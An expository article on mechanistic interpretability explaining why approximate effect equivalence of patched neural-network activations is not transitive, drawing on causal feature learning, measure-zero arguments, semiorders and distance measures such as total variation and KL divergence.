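# Approximate Effect Equivalence in Neural Network Activation Spaces: Why Near-Equality Is Not Transitive and What That Means for Macro-Variables

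## What does it mean for two activations to have the same effect?

Two internal states of a neural network are effect-equivalent when putting the network into either one leads to exactly the same output. The notion comes up in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs. A single layer of a large language model holds thousands of numbers for every word of input, too many to reason about one at a time. If many different states lead to the same output, a researcher can treat them as one and describe the layer by a short list of groups.

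Two activations are approximately effect-equivalent when their effects are nearly, rather than exactly, the same. This relation is not transitive, since a can have nearly the same effect as b, and b as c, while a and c have clearly different effects. Exact equivalence sorts activations into separate groups automatically, but with approximate equivalence someone has to choose where each group ends.

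### Setting an activation and watching the output

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector (a list of numbers) called the layer's activation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate vector for each token at each layer. An activation of a language model is therefore the vector at one layer and one token position. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token.

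Activation patching replaces one of these vectors with another and lets the rest of the network run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with landmarks. We run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then we run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting the activation at a chosen place with the saved one, and compare the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" with those from an unpatched run on the Colosseum prompt. The patched output usually lands somewhere between the outputs the two prompts give by themselves. If it moves a long way towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information about the landmark.

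The effect of an activation x is the distribution over outputs that follows from such a replacement:

E(x) = P(output | activation set to x)

The computation after the patch is deterministic, so each x has exactly one effect. The probabilities in E(x) are the model's next-token probabilities and do not come from experimental noise.

E also depends on the layer and position, the prompt, and the choice of output, which the formula leaves out. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which a component C switches on only when components A and B are both on. In a run where B is off, switching A on changes nothing, so A's two values have the same effect. In a run where B is on, switching A on also switches C on, so the same two values have different effects. A claim that two activations have the same effect is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the run. Everything below holds the prompt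 and the measured output fixed unless stated otherwise.

The word "set" in the definition also matters because, on ordinary text, an activation can predict the output without producing it. The same prompt also shaped many other activations that feed into the output. In the same way, a barometer's needle predicts the weather but does not change it. Patching sets the activation directly, like moving the needle by hand, so it tests whether the activation affects the output.

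*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often put a network into states that it never reaches unaided. In the paper's simplest case, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around a centre. Patching combines the first coordinate of a point at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of a point at (0, r), both measured from the centre. The resulting vector, (r, r), is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The network still computes an output from it, so E is well defined there, but whether E's value there matters is a separate question. A claim about effect equivalence should therefore state whether it covers every possible vector or only those that the network produces on real inputs.

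### From equal effects to a partition

Two activations x and y are effect-equivalent, written x ~ y, when E(x) = E(y). This relation inherits three properties from equality. It is reflexive (x ~ x), symmetric (if x ~ y, then y ~ x), and transitive (if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z). A relation with all three properties is called an equivalence relation.

An equivalence relation divides its space into a partition, a set of groups (cells) that do not overlap and together cover the space. To prove this, let [x] be the set of all items equivalent to x. Since x ~ x, every item lies in at least one set, so the sets cover the space. Now suppose that [x] and [y] share an item z, and take any w in [x]. Then w ~ x, x ~ z and z ~ y, so by transitivity w ~ y, and w is in [y]. By the same argument, every member of [y] is in [x]. Two sets that share an item are therefore the same set.

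Only one partition matches a given equivalence relation, so the researcher has no further choice to make. If a partition puts two items together exactly when they are equivalent, the cell that contains x must be [x].

The middle step of that proof uses transitivity, and the result fails without it. Let a be related to b, and b to c, but not a to c. Then [a] = {a, b}, [b] = {a, b, c} and [c] = {b, c}, which are three different, overlapping sets. A partition that respected the relation would have to group b with both a and c, which would put the unrelated a and c together. Any partition of the three items must therefore violate the relation somewhere, and the relation does not determine where.

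The simplest case of exactly equal effects comes from linear algebra. Suppose the network uses an activation h only by multiplying it by a matrix W. Adding any vector v with Wv = 0 then has no effect, since W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh. The cells are parallel flat sheets, each made up of one activation plus every such v. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from a matrix to any downstream computation ψ. Their behavioural null-space, relative to a set X of activations, contains every shift v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) at all x in X. This condition is stricter than effect equivalence, because the same shift must preserve the output everywhere in X, whereas two particular activations can have the same effect even if the shift between them changes the output elsewhere. They warn that a shift that preserves the final output may still change what happens in the layers between, so it may undermine claims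 about parts of the computation even though it doesn't affect claims about the whole.

### The definition in causal feature learning

The grouping of states by their effects has its clearest statement outside interpretability. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, wanted to know what it is in an image that causes a behaviour, for instance the firing of a neuron. An image has a vast number of pixels, and no single pixel is a sensible candidate. So they define an operation man(I = i), which changes the image to i and leaves every other variable in the world as it was, and they put two images in the same causal class when the two manipulations give the behaviour the same probability. The same three researchers (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, generalise this to effects that are themselves highly detailed:

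i₁ ~ i₂ if and only if P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every possible effect j

The resulting cells form the causal partition. A macro-variable is a coarse variable with one value for each cell, and the micro-variable's values are the detailed states, here the images. Replacing images with activations and man with patching gives the effect equivalence defined above.

In their simulated example, a hundred artificial neurons respond to images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fall into a 30 Hz rhythm, also with probability 0.8. The bars' positions and the pixel noise have no effect, so thousands of different images fall into four causal classes. Images are grouped only by their effects, so those in the same class can be far apart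 in image space.

Someone who knows such a partition can predict the result of every possible manipulation by testing one representative of each cell. It is also the coarsest partition that keeps all the causal information, so splitting its cells further adds none. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) includes an appendix proof that arrives at the same cells. The proof considers codes that compress detailed states into exactly as many values as there are causal classes, and shows that the codes that keep the most control over the outcome are the causal classes themselves.

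Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt also compare this causal partition with the observational one, which groups two images together if the behaviour is equally likely after *seeing* either. The observational partition is usually finer, because it also separates images that differ only in signs of a hidden common cause. Their Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that, except in a set of cases with measure zero, the causal partition merges some of the observational cells. This saves a lot of work when experiments are hard to run. It matters less inside a neural network, where anyone with the weights can set an activation directly.

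An activation constitutes the coarse state it belongs to, as pixels constitute the features of an image. Neither the micro-variable (the activation) nor the macro-variable (the coarse state) causes the other, and nobody can change the coarse state without changing the activation. To set a macro-variable C to the value c, Chalupka and colleagues set the system to any detailed state that belongs to c. The choice doesn't matter, because all the detailed states in c have the same effect.

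### Why a badly drawn cell is a problem

Total cholesterol is an example of a variable whose cells contain members with different effects. It is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease in the example, and HDL, which prevents it. The example comes from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004), and Chalupka and colleagues use it to motivate their own definition. Spirtes and Scheines assign made-up probabilities to the four combinations of LDL and HDL levels, then change them to create a contrasting case.

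| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, original case | Heart disease, altered case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the original case, setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on the risk of heart disease. The risk is 0.1 if the treatment raises HDL and lowers LDL, and 0.8 if it does the opposite. With the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume for the two components, the risk in the whole population is about 0.48, so the intervention may help a great deal or do great harm. They call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial wouldn't expose the problem, because it would measure only the effect of whichever drug it happened to use. Averaging wouldn't help either, because about 61% of the people who happen to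 have medium cholesterol in this population get heart disease, which is not the risk for either of the two kinds of people in the group.

The causal partition avoids this by construction. In the original case, all four combinations have different effects, so each gets its own cell. Total cholesterol is therefore not a macro-variable for heart disease, because its medium value covers two cells. In the altered case, both combinations that produce medium total cholesterol give 0.3, so the causal partition has three cells, which correspond exactly to low, medium and high total cholesterol.

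Even then, the variable is good for only one purpose. Spirtes and Scheines include another illness that HDL alone causes, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. For that illness, "medium total cholesterol" is still ambiguous. In his thesis *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, Chalupka (2017) concludes more generally that macro-variables are task-specific, and that there is no single correct way to group the detailed states until someone has chosen an effect.

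Interpretability researchers often treat a large set of activations as one value of a coarse variable, as when they report that a layer "represents the city as Paris." This suggests that setting the layer to any activation in the set will make the model behave as if the city were Paris. If some of those activations push the output one way and others push it another way, the label, like "medium cholesterol," groups together states with different effects.

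### Six activations and two outputs

Suppose that a model can give only two answers, "Paris" and "Rome", and that a researcher patches six different vectors, x₁ to x₆, into the same place in the model. The probability of "Paris" then determines the whole output distribution.

| Activation | P("Paris"), prompt A | P("Paris"), prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
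| x₄ | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| x₅ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| x₆ | 0.6 | 0.1 |

On prompt A, grouping the activations by equal effects gives the partition {x₁, x₂, x₄}, {x₃, x₅}, {x₆}. Of the 203 ways to divide six activations into groups, this is the only one that puts two activations together exactly when their effects are equal. The macro-variable has three values, one for each group, which one might name "strongly Paris", "mostly Rome" and "leaning Paris". A researcher who tests x₁ on this prompt also learns the effects of x₂ and x₄.

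Moving x₆ into the first cell would make "set the variable to Paris" ambiguous between 0.9 and 0.6. Splitting x₄ off from x₁ and x₂ would create two values with the same effect, which is harmless but unnecessary.

The partition depends on the prompt and on which output is recorded. Recording only the more probable answer on prompt A gives two cells, {x₁, x₂, x₄, x₆} and {x₃, x₅}, so x₆ now legitimately belongs with x₁, x₂ and x₄. Recording the full probabilities on prompt B gives {x₁, x₄}, {x₂}, {x₃, x₅, x₆}. Cells that hold for both prompts must keep every distinction found on either one, which gives {x₁, x₄}, {x₂}, {x₃, x₅}, {x₆}. Adding more prompts can split these cells but cannot merge them.

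This grouping requires effects to be exactly equal. If x₄ had given 0.9001 on prompt A, it would no longer belong to its cell. Chalupka and colleagues' theory assumes discrete variables, but activations are continuous vectors. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* that when every state has a different effect, the strict definition puts each state in its own cell, so the macro-variable is no coarser than the variable it was meant to summarise.

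## Why are effects almost never exactly equal?

The definition of effect equivalence requires exact equality, which the researchers who proposed it doubt ever occurs. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) call the strict conditions for a non-trivial macro-variable, one whose cells hold more than one detailed state, a "measure-zero event". They conclude that any science that uses macro-variables must presuppose that the conditions hold "at least approximately". In their own study, they sorted 13,140 maps of Pacific winds and as many of sea temperatures into four groups each, then tried other numbers of groups, rather than looking for exact classes.

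They state the claim without proof, but the argument for a finite system is short. A set has measure zero when it takes up no length, area or volume in the space around it. The diagonal of a square contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a random point in the square has probability zero of lying exactly on it. The system's effects can be written as a table with one row for each detailed state and one column for each possible effect. If the table's probabilities are drawn from a continuous distribution, any two given rows match with probability zero, because every entry would have to match. There are finitely many pairs of rows, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. Every state then has its own cell, and the macro-variable is trivial.

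This argument assumes the table is a random draw, which it often isn't. The simulated neurons that respond to bars have exact classes because the programmers wrote a rule that doesn't depend on where the bars are. Whether the claim holds for a neural network therefore depends on which differences have no effect because of the network's structure.

### Counting dimensions

The argument from a finite table does not carry over directly because there are infinitely many possible activations, but a geometric argument can replace it. Suppose E is a smooth map from an activation with d numbers to an effect described by k numbers. An exact cell is then a level set of E, meaning all the activations that share one effect.

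On a hiking map, d is 2 (the position) and k is 1 (the height), and the level sets are the contour lines. All points on a contour have the same height, so the cells are non-trivial, but each contour has no area, and there is one for every possible height. Fixing k numbers removes k degrees of freedom, so when k is smaller than d, a level set typically has d − k dimensions. If a model can give only two answers, k is 1, so for patched vectors of 4,096 numbers each cell is a surface of 4,095 dimensions. Three of the six activations in the Paris and Rome example gave exactly 0.9, but for vectors taken from real prompts, that would be like three random places having exactly the same height. A macro-variable whose cells are these level sets summarises nothing, because its value is just the effect itself.

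When k is larger than d, the cells usually shrink to points. A pair of activations has 2d coordinates, and requiring equal effects imposes k equations on them, so the pairs with equal effects form a set of dimension 2d − k. There are typically no such pairs when k exceeds 2d, but a few may remain when k is between d and 2d. For example, a curve drawn on paper (d = 1, k = 2) can cross itself, and a small nudge moves the crossing without removing it. In three-dimensional space (k = 3), the slightest nudge separates the two strands.

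Mathematicians call such statements generic because they hold for all smooth maps except unusual ones. A trained network could be one of these exceptions, so a generic statement doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network.

### The last layer of OLMo-7B

The open language model OLMo-7B has activations of 4,096 numbers and an output of 50,304 tokens, as listed in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024). *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 50,280 of these are real tokens, and the other 24 pad the matrix to a size that suits the hardware. The probabilities must add up to one, so k is 50,303. That is far more than twice 4,096, so by the generic count every activation has its own effect.

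At the last layer, the remaining computation is short enough to check. The model normalises the activation h, multiplies the result by a matrix W to get one score (a logit) per token, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one.

The first question is whether the steps after normalisation can give the same output for different vectors. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) show in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the logits of such a model occupy a subspace of at most d dimensions, here 4,096 out of 50,304. The subspace has exactly d dimensions if W has full rank, which they assume for convenience. In that case, different vectors always give different logits. The softmax gives the same probabilities for any two sets of logits that differ by the same constant for every token,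 because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Two different vectors therefore give the same probabilities only if their difference v is such that Wv has the same value for all 50,304 tokens. With probability one, a randomly drawn W has no such v. For a real model, anyone with the weights can test this numerically by appending a column of ones to W and checking whether the rank rises to 4,097.

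Normalisation upsets the count. As *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes it, this step maps the activations onto the surface of a sphere, which the linear layer then stretches into an ellipse. OLMo uses a version without learned parameters:

LN(h) = (h − m) / √(s² + δ)

Here m is the mean of the entries of h, s is their standard deviation, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adding the same number b to every entry of h raises m by b but leaves s and each entry's difference from m unchanged. The activations h and h + b(1, …, 1) therefore have exactly the same effect for every b, and each exact cell contains a line. The generic count does not account for these lines because the designers built the symmetry in. The activations h and 2h have only nearly the same effect. If s is 1 and δ is 10⁻⁵, doubling h changes the normalised vector by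 about four parts in a million.

### What is proved for real networks

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of the generic argument with a theorem. It proves that if a transformer's initial parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one, any two different prompts give different final-layer activations at the last token, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps.

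The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. To rule out the first case, the paper constructs one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, this setting switches off everything except the embeddings. If they differ earlier, it makes one attention head attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. Training does not change the result, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot map a region with positive volume into the measure-zero set where the activations are equal.

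Different activations could still lead to the same output. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, sketch an extension to next-token distributions, which they say follows immediately from the earlier proof. They choose an output matrix that gives the two prompts different most likely tokens, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. So if a researcher groups unpatched runs by exactly equal outputs, each group contains a single prompt, and the macro-variable is a list of prompts.

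Neither result covers every vector that a researcher might patch in. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the parts of a transformer are "clearly non-injective" as functions of arbitrary vectors, and the lines produced by normalisation are an example. Their theorem also compares whole runs on different prompts, whereas patching mixes two runs. But the same fact about analytic functions gives a weaker result for patching. If every component of the network is analytic, then for a fixed activation x, the squared distance between E(y) and E(x) is an analytic function of y. So unless patching at that place never changes the output, the exact cell of x, meaning the set of activations with exactly the same effect as x, has measure zero. This holds at any layer and for any k, although the cell need not be a single point.

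Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions by comparing the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶, which is consistent with the theorem. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. The theorem sets no minimum distance, so a difference of 10⁻³⁰ would satisfy it as well as a difference of 1.

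Being distinct in this sense is also weak evidence that a network treats two inputs differently in any way that matters. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if every layer is injective and some milder conditions hold, a sufficiently complex map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task.

### Where exact equality does occur

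Effects can be exactly equal in networks with ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so all negative inputs have exactly the same effect when patched in. ReLU is not analytic, so the theorem does not apply to it. This exception is narrower for a whole activation, because a transformer also carries the activation forward along a path that bypasses the unit. OLMo uses a smooth alternative called SwiGLU. Its gate function, in the standard form, outputs about −0.00045 for an input of −10 and about −0.00000004 for an input of −20, so two strongly negative inputs have nearly but not exactly the same effect.

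Saturation can also make different outputs come out equal. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and approaches 1 for large inputs without reaching it. Inputs of 20 and 30 give different outputs in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic both outputs round to exactly 1, because that is the closest number the format can represent.

Rounding affects every other step too. Groeneveld and colleagues ran most of OLMo's training computations in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so it stores 1.001 and 1.002 as the same number. Rounding can also make quantities differ when they would be equal in exact arithmetic. The result of adding floating-point numbers depends on their order, so shifting every entry of h by b may change the last digits of the normalised vector. Rounding seems rarely to give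 two prompts the same activation. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 and 4 bits and found no such collisions, and the closest activations were further apart than at full precision.

The most important exception in practice arises when we record less of the output. If the effect is only the model's top token, a continuum of activations maps to at most 50,304 possible effects, so some cells must be large. At OLMo's last layer, a token is the top token wherever its logit exceeds all the others. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so the token's cell is a solid region with flat sides. Activations in the same cell have exactly equal effects, so the cells form a genuine partition. Sutter and colleagues use the top token as the output when they compare a network with an algorithm.

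Dividing activations into cells by the model's most likely answer creates a boundary that has little to do with how different the effects are. In a model with two answers, activations that give "Paris" a probability of 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different cells, while 0.51 and 0.99 share one. The official US definition of El Niño also uses a cutoff, a sea temperature 0.5°C above normal. Chalupka and colleagues wanted to test whether El Niño is more than a convention of this kind, so they looked for it without using the threshold.

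### What finite data can show

A researcher can read next-token probabilities directly from the model but has to estimate most other effects. To recover the classes of bar images, Chalupka and colleagues simulate one neural response to each of 10,000 images, estimate the response probabilities, cluster the estimates, and merge clusters with similar effects. The procedure never tests for exact equality, even though the classes are defined by it.

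The same problem arises with a language model when an effect can only be measured by sampling, such as how often long answers contain a refusal. Suppose we sample 10,000 answers after patching in x and 10,000 after patching in y, and half of the answers are refusals in both cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two refusal rates is about ±1.4 percentage points, so the data are consistent with equality but also with a true difference of one point. Four times as many samples would halve the interval, but no finite number would reduce it to zero. Data can refute equality, and they can support the claim that two effects differ by at most ε if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, but they cannot establish that the effects are equal.

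### Near-equality with a tolerance

The usual remedy is to choose a measure D of the difference between two effects and a tolerance ε, the largest difference that still counts as nearly the same:

x ~ε y if and only if D(E(x), E(y)) ≤ ε

When ε is 0 and D is zero only for identical effects, the relation is exact effect equivalence. When ε is positive, the relation is still reflexive, and it is symmetric if D is, but it may not be transitive.

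The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs, so a tolerance of 0.01 means that the probability of any set of outputs differs by at most one percentage point.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outputs. It measures how strongly, on average, an output drawn from p is evidence that it came from p rather than q. KL gives great weight to rare outputs, depends on the order of p and q, and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Researchers who want a symmetric relation can use the larger of the two divergences, p from q or q from p. The table compares the measures on two pairs of effects.

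| P("Paris") after x | P("Paris") after y | Total variation | KL of x's effect from y's | KL of y's effect from x's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 0.0362 | 0.0095 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, both pairs count as nearly the same under total variation. Under KL, the first pair is well within the tolerance, but whether the second is depends on the direction. From y to x, the probability of "Rome" rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, which has little effect on total variation. Whether that change matters depends on what "Rome" stands for. If it stood for a dangerous action, KL would be the safer choice.

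The L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors, can apply to probabilities, logits or activations further down the network. Janiak and colleagues use it on the last layer's activations, before the output matrix and the softmax. This takes little compute, but it doesn't measure the distance between output distributions. In OLMo-7B, for instance, adding 1 to all 4,096 entries of a last-layer activation moves it an L2 distance of 64 but leaves the next-token probabilities exactly the same.

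## Why is "nearly the same effect" not transitive?

Each comparison between two effects allows a small difference, and small differences can add up to a large one. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and patching in the activations a, b and c gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 respectively. If two effects count as nearly the same when their total variation distance is at most 0.10, then a and b have nearly the same effect, and so do b and c, because each pair differs by 0.08. But a and c differ by 0.16, so their effects are not nearly the same.

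A smaller tolerance doesn't solve the problem. With a tolerance of 0.05, the three activations all count as different, but activations with probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 fail in the same way. If effects can take every value in some range, then for any tolerance ε that is small compared with the range, three activations with effects p, p + 0.8ε and p + 1.6ε break transitivity.

In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré describes the same pattern in experiments where people could not tell a weight of 10 grammes from one of 11, or 11 from 12, but could easily tell 10 from 12. He wrote the result as A = B, B = C, A < C, and considered it an intolerable contradiction. He resolved it by supposing that A and B really do differ, but that our senses are too coarse to detect the difference. He argued that a better instrument wouldn't help, because between any two things it can distinguish there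 will be a third that it can't distinguish from either. The effects of activations are exact numbers, so a contradiction arises only if we treat "within 0.10" as "equal".

Near-equality is transitive at every tolerance exactly when D(x, z) is never more than the larger of D(x, y) and D(y, z). A distance with this property is an ultrametric. The property is sufficient because if D(x, y) and D(y, z) are both at most ε, then D(x, z) is too. It is necessary because if ε is the larger of D(x, y) and D(y, z), then x ~ε y and y ~ε z, so transitivity requires D(x, z) ≤ ε. For example, a measure that is 0 when two activations have the same top token and 1 when they don't is an ultrametric. Total variation is not an ultrametric, as a, b and c show.

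### Semiorders and tolerance spaces

The same problem arises with preferences in economics. Utility theory generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that a person's options fall into classes of equally good ones. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that people cannot perceive utility that precisely. He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups ranging from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the last.

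Luce's remedy was the semiorder, an ordering that ignores differences too small to notice. *Vagueness, Tolerance and Non-Transitive Entailment* (van Rooij, 2011) defines it by giving each item x a score f(x) and ranking x above y exactly when f(x) > f(y) + ε, so neither ranks above the other when |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε. If f(x) is the probability of "Paris" in a model with two answers, this last condition is near-equality of effects. The paper uses semiorders to analyse the sorites paradox, in which a row of people, each imperceptibly shorter than the last, seems to show that a short person is tall.

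In a semiorder, one activation can be nearly the same as two clearly different activations, but not as three that all clearly differ from each other. If x ranks above y and y above z, the scores of x and z are more than 2ε apart, so no activation's score can be within ε of both.

This limit disappears when a model has more than two answers. Suppose an activation v gives each of three answers a probability of 1/3, and three other activations each add 0.10 to a different answer and take 0.05 from each of the other two. Each of the three is 0.10 from v in total variation, but they are 0.15 from each other. At a tolerance of 0.10, v has nearly the same effect as each of the three, but no two of the three have nearly the same effect as each other. The effects of activations in a language model don't generally lie along a single line, so they don't generally form a semiorder.

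A tolerance relation is more general than an equivalence relation because it only has to be reflexive and symmetric. According to the survey *Tolerance spaces*, E. C. Zeeman formally introduced sets with such a relation in 1962, building on Poincaré's sequences of almost identical sensations. Sossinsky (1986), in *Tolerance Space Theory and Some Applications*, describes the notion as formalising resemblance.

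### How far a chain can drift

An ε-chain is a sequence of activations x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which each neighbouring pair has effects within ε of each other. If D satisfies the triangle inequality, the ends of the chain cannot be further apart than the sum of the steps:

D(E(x₀), E(xₙ)) ≤ D(E(x₀), E(x₁)) + … + D(E(xₙ₋₁), E(xₙ)) ≤ nε

Ten steps at a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore change the probability of any set of outputs by at most 0.10. The two ends of the chain differ by that much only if every step is as large as possible and goes in the same direction, and they may be much closer if the steps partly cancel. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once n reaches 1/ε. At a tolerance of 0.01, a chain of a hundred steps could link an activation that always leads to "Paris" with one that never does.

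*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this worst case in labelled Markov chains, which are systems that move at random between labelled states. Two states are ε-bisimilar if they have the same label and each can imitate the other's moves, up to a probability of ε, by moving to ε-bisimilar states. In the example, n + 1 states form a sequence in which neighbours are (1/n)-bisimilar, but the first state moves to a particular target with probability 0 and the last with probability 1. The tolerances add, so if s is within ε₁ of t, and t is within ε₂ of u, then s is within ε₁ + ε₂ of u. Spork and colleagues also suggest that transitivity is not always desirable, since it would force the two ends of such a sequence to count as alike.

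Small differences can also add up over a long output. Spork and colleagues cite a theorem that the probability of any set of k-step paths differs by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ between two ε-bisimilar states, and they give an example that reaches this limit. The theorem applies to a language model if two activations give next-token distributions within ε of each other after every possible continuation. At a tolerance of 0.01, the probability that a 100-token answer contains a refusal, for example, could still differ by up to 0.63. A researcher interested in whole answers therefore needs a much smaller tolerance for single tokens or has to compare whole answers directly.

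### KL divergence has no such bound

KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the argument for the drift bound doesn't work for it, and the bound is false for KL divergence. The table compares three measures on activations that give "Paris" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The KL values use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Measure | From 0.5 to 0.25 | From 0.25 to 0.1 | Sum of the steps | From 0.5 to 0.1 directly |
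|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| KL divergence | 0.144 | 0.092 | 0.236 | 0.511 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.184 | 0.141 | 0.325 | 0.319 |

With a KL tolerance of 0.15, both steps count as small. The drift bound would limit the total to 0.30, but the actual divergence is 0.511. Using the larger of the two KL directions doesn't restore the bound, because the table already lists the larger one for all three comparisons.

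No other multiple of ε would work as a bound either. Consider probabilities of 0.03, 0.001 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. The KL divergences for the two steps are 0.073 and 0.099 nats, but the divergence from the first probability directly to the third is 3.07 nats. The fall from 0.001 to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ adds little to the second step because KL weights it by only 0.001, whereas the direct comparison starts from 0.03 and weights the same fall thirty times as heavily. By making the middle probability smaller still, and adjusting the other two to match, we can make the direct divergence as large as we like while both steps stay below 0.1.

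A bound on the KL divergence of each step does limit how far a chain can move in total variation. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), so after n steps of at most ε nats each, the total variation between the ends is at most n√(ε/2). But total variation gives little weight to rare outputs, and a researcher may have chosen KL because it gives them more.

The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids the problem because it is a true metric, so the drift bound holds for it. It is the square root of the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their equal mixture. It is also less sensitive than KL to rare outputs, because it never exceeds √(ln 2), or about 0.83.

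### A connected set collapses into one class

One way to restore transitivity is to take the transitive closure, which puts two activations in the same class whenever an ε-chain joins them. This always gives a partition, but on a continuous space the partition usually has only one cell.

If the effect E varies continuously over a connected set X, then for every ε above zero, an ε-chain in X joins any two members of X. A set is connected if we cannot split it into two non-empty open parts. A part is open if every point in it has a small neighbourhood in which all points of the set belong to the same part. The straight line between any two activations is connected, and so is the space of all vectors of 4,096 numbers.

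To prove it, pick an activation x in X, and let C be the set of all activations reachable from x by an ε-chain within X.

- C is open. If y is in C, continuity ensures that every activation close enough to y has an effect within ε of E(y). One more link in the chain reaches it, so it is also in C.
- The rest of X is open too. If z is not in C, every activation close enough to z has an effect within ε of E(z). If any of them were in C, one more link would reach z, and z would be in C after all.

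So C and the rest of X are both open. Since X is connected, one of them must be empty. C contains x, so C is the whole of X.

The proof doesn't use the triangle inequality, so it also covers symmetric KL, given that softmax probabilities are never exactly zero. Poincaré had already used such chains to define a continuum as a system of sensations in which we can pass from any one to any other through a series where each is indistinguishable from the one before.

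On a connected set, the transitive closure of ~ε relates every pair of points for any ε > 0, so it merges all the level sets of E into a single cell. If ~ε is transitive, it equals its closure, so all the effects lie within ε of each other. For positive ε, the relation is therefore transitive only when ε is at least as large as the biggest difference between any two effects, and no intermediate tolerance gives a useful partition.

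In most networks, next-token probabilities vary continuously with the activation, because matrix multiplication, normalisation, ReLU and the softmax are all continuous. But in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its sub-networks, the probabilities can jump where the choice of sub-networks changes. The top token also changes abruptly, so grouping activations by top token can divide a connected space into several cells.

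The theorem doesn't apply to the activations that a network produces on real prompts. A language model accepts a limited number of tokens, so it can produce only finitely many such activations, and a finite set of separate points isn't connected. Researchers who patch in arbitrary vectors, or vectors partway between two natural activations, can't rely on this exception, because those vectors may fill the gaps in a chain of activations, each with nearly the same effect as the next.

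### When the relation is transitive on a finite sample

We can draw a finite sample of activations as a graph, with a node for each activation and an edge between each pair whose effects are within ε of each other. A connected component is a set of nodes connected to each other by paths of edges, and to no other nodes. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge. The relation ~ε is transitive on the sample if and only if every connected component is a clique.

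Suppose every component is a clique. If x ~ε y and y ~ε z, then x and z are in the same component, so they share an edge and x ~ε z. Conversely, suppose ~ε is transitive, and let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be a path between two members of a component. Transitivity gives x₀ ~ε x₂ from the first two edges, then x₀ ~ε x₃ by adding the third edge, and so on until x₀ ~ε xₙ. Every pair in the component therefore shares an edge.

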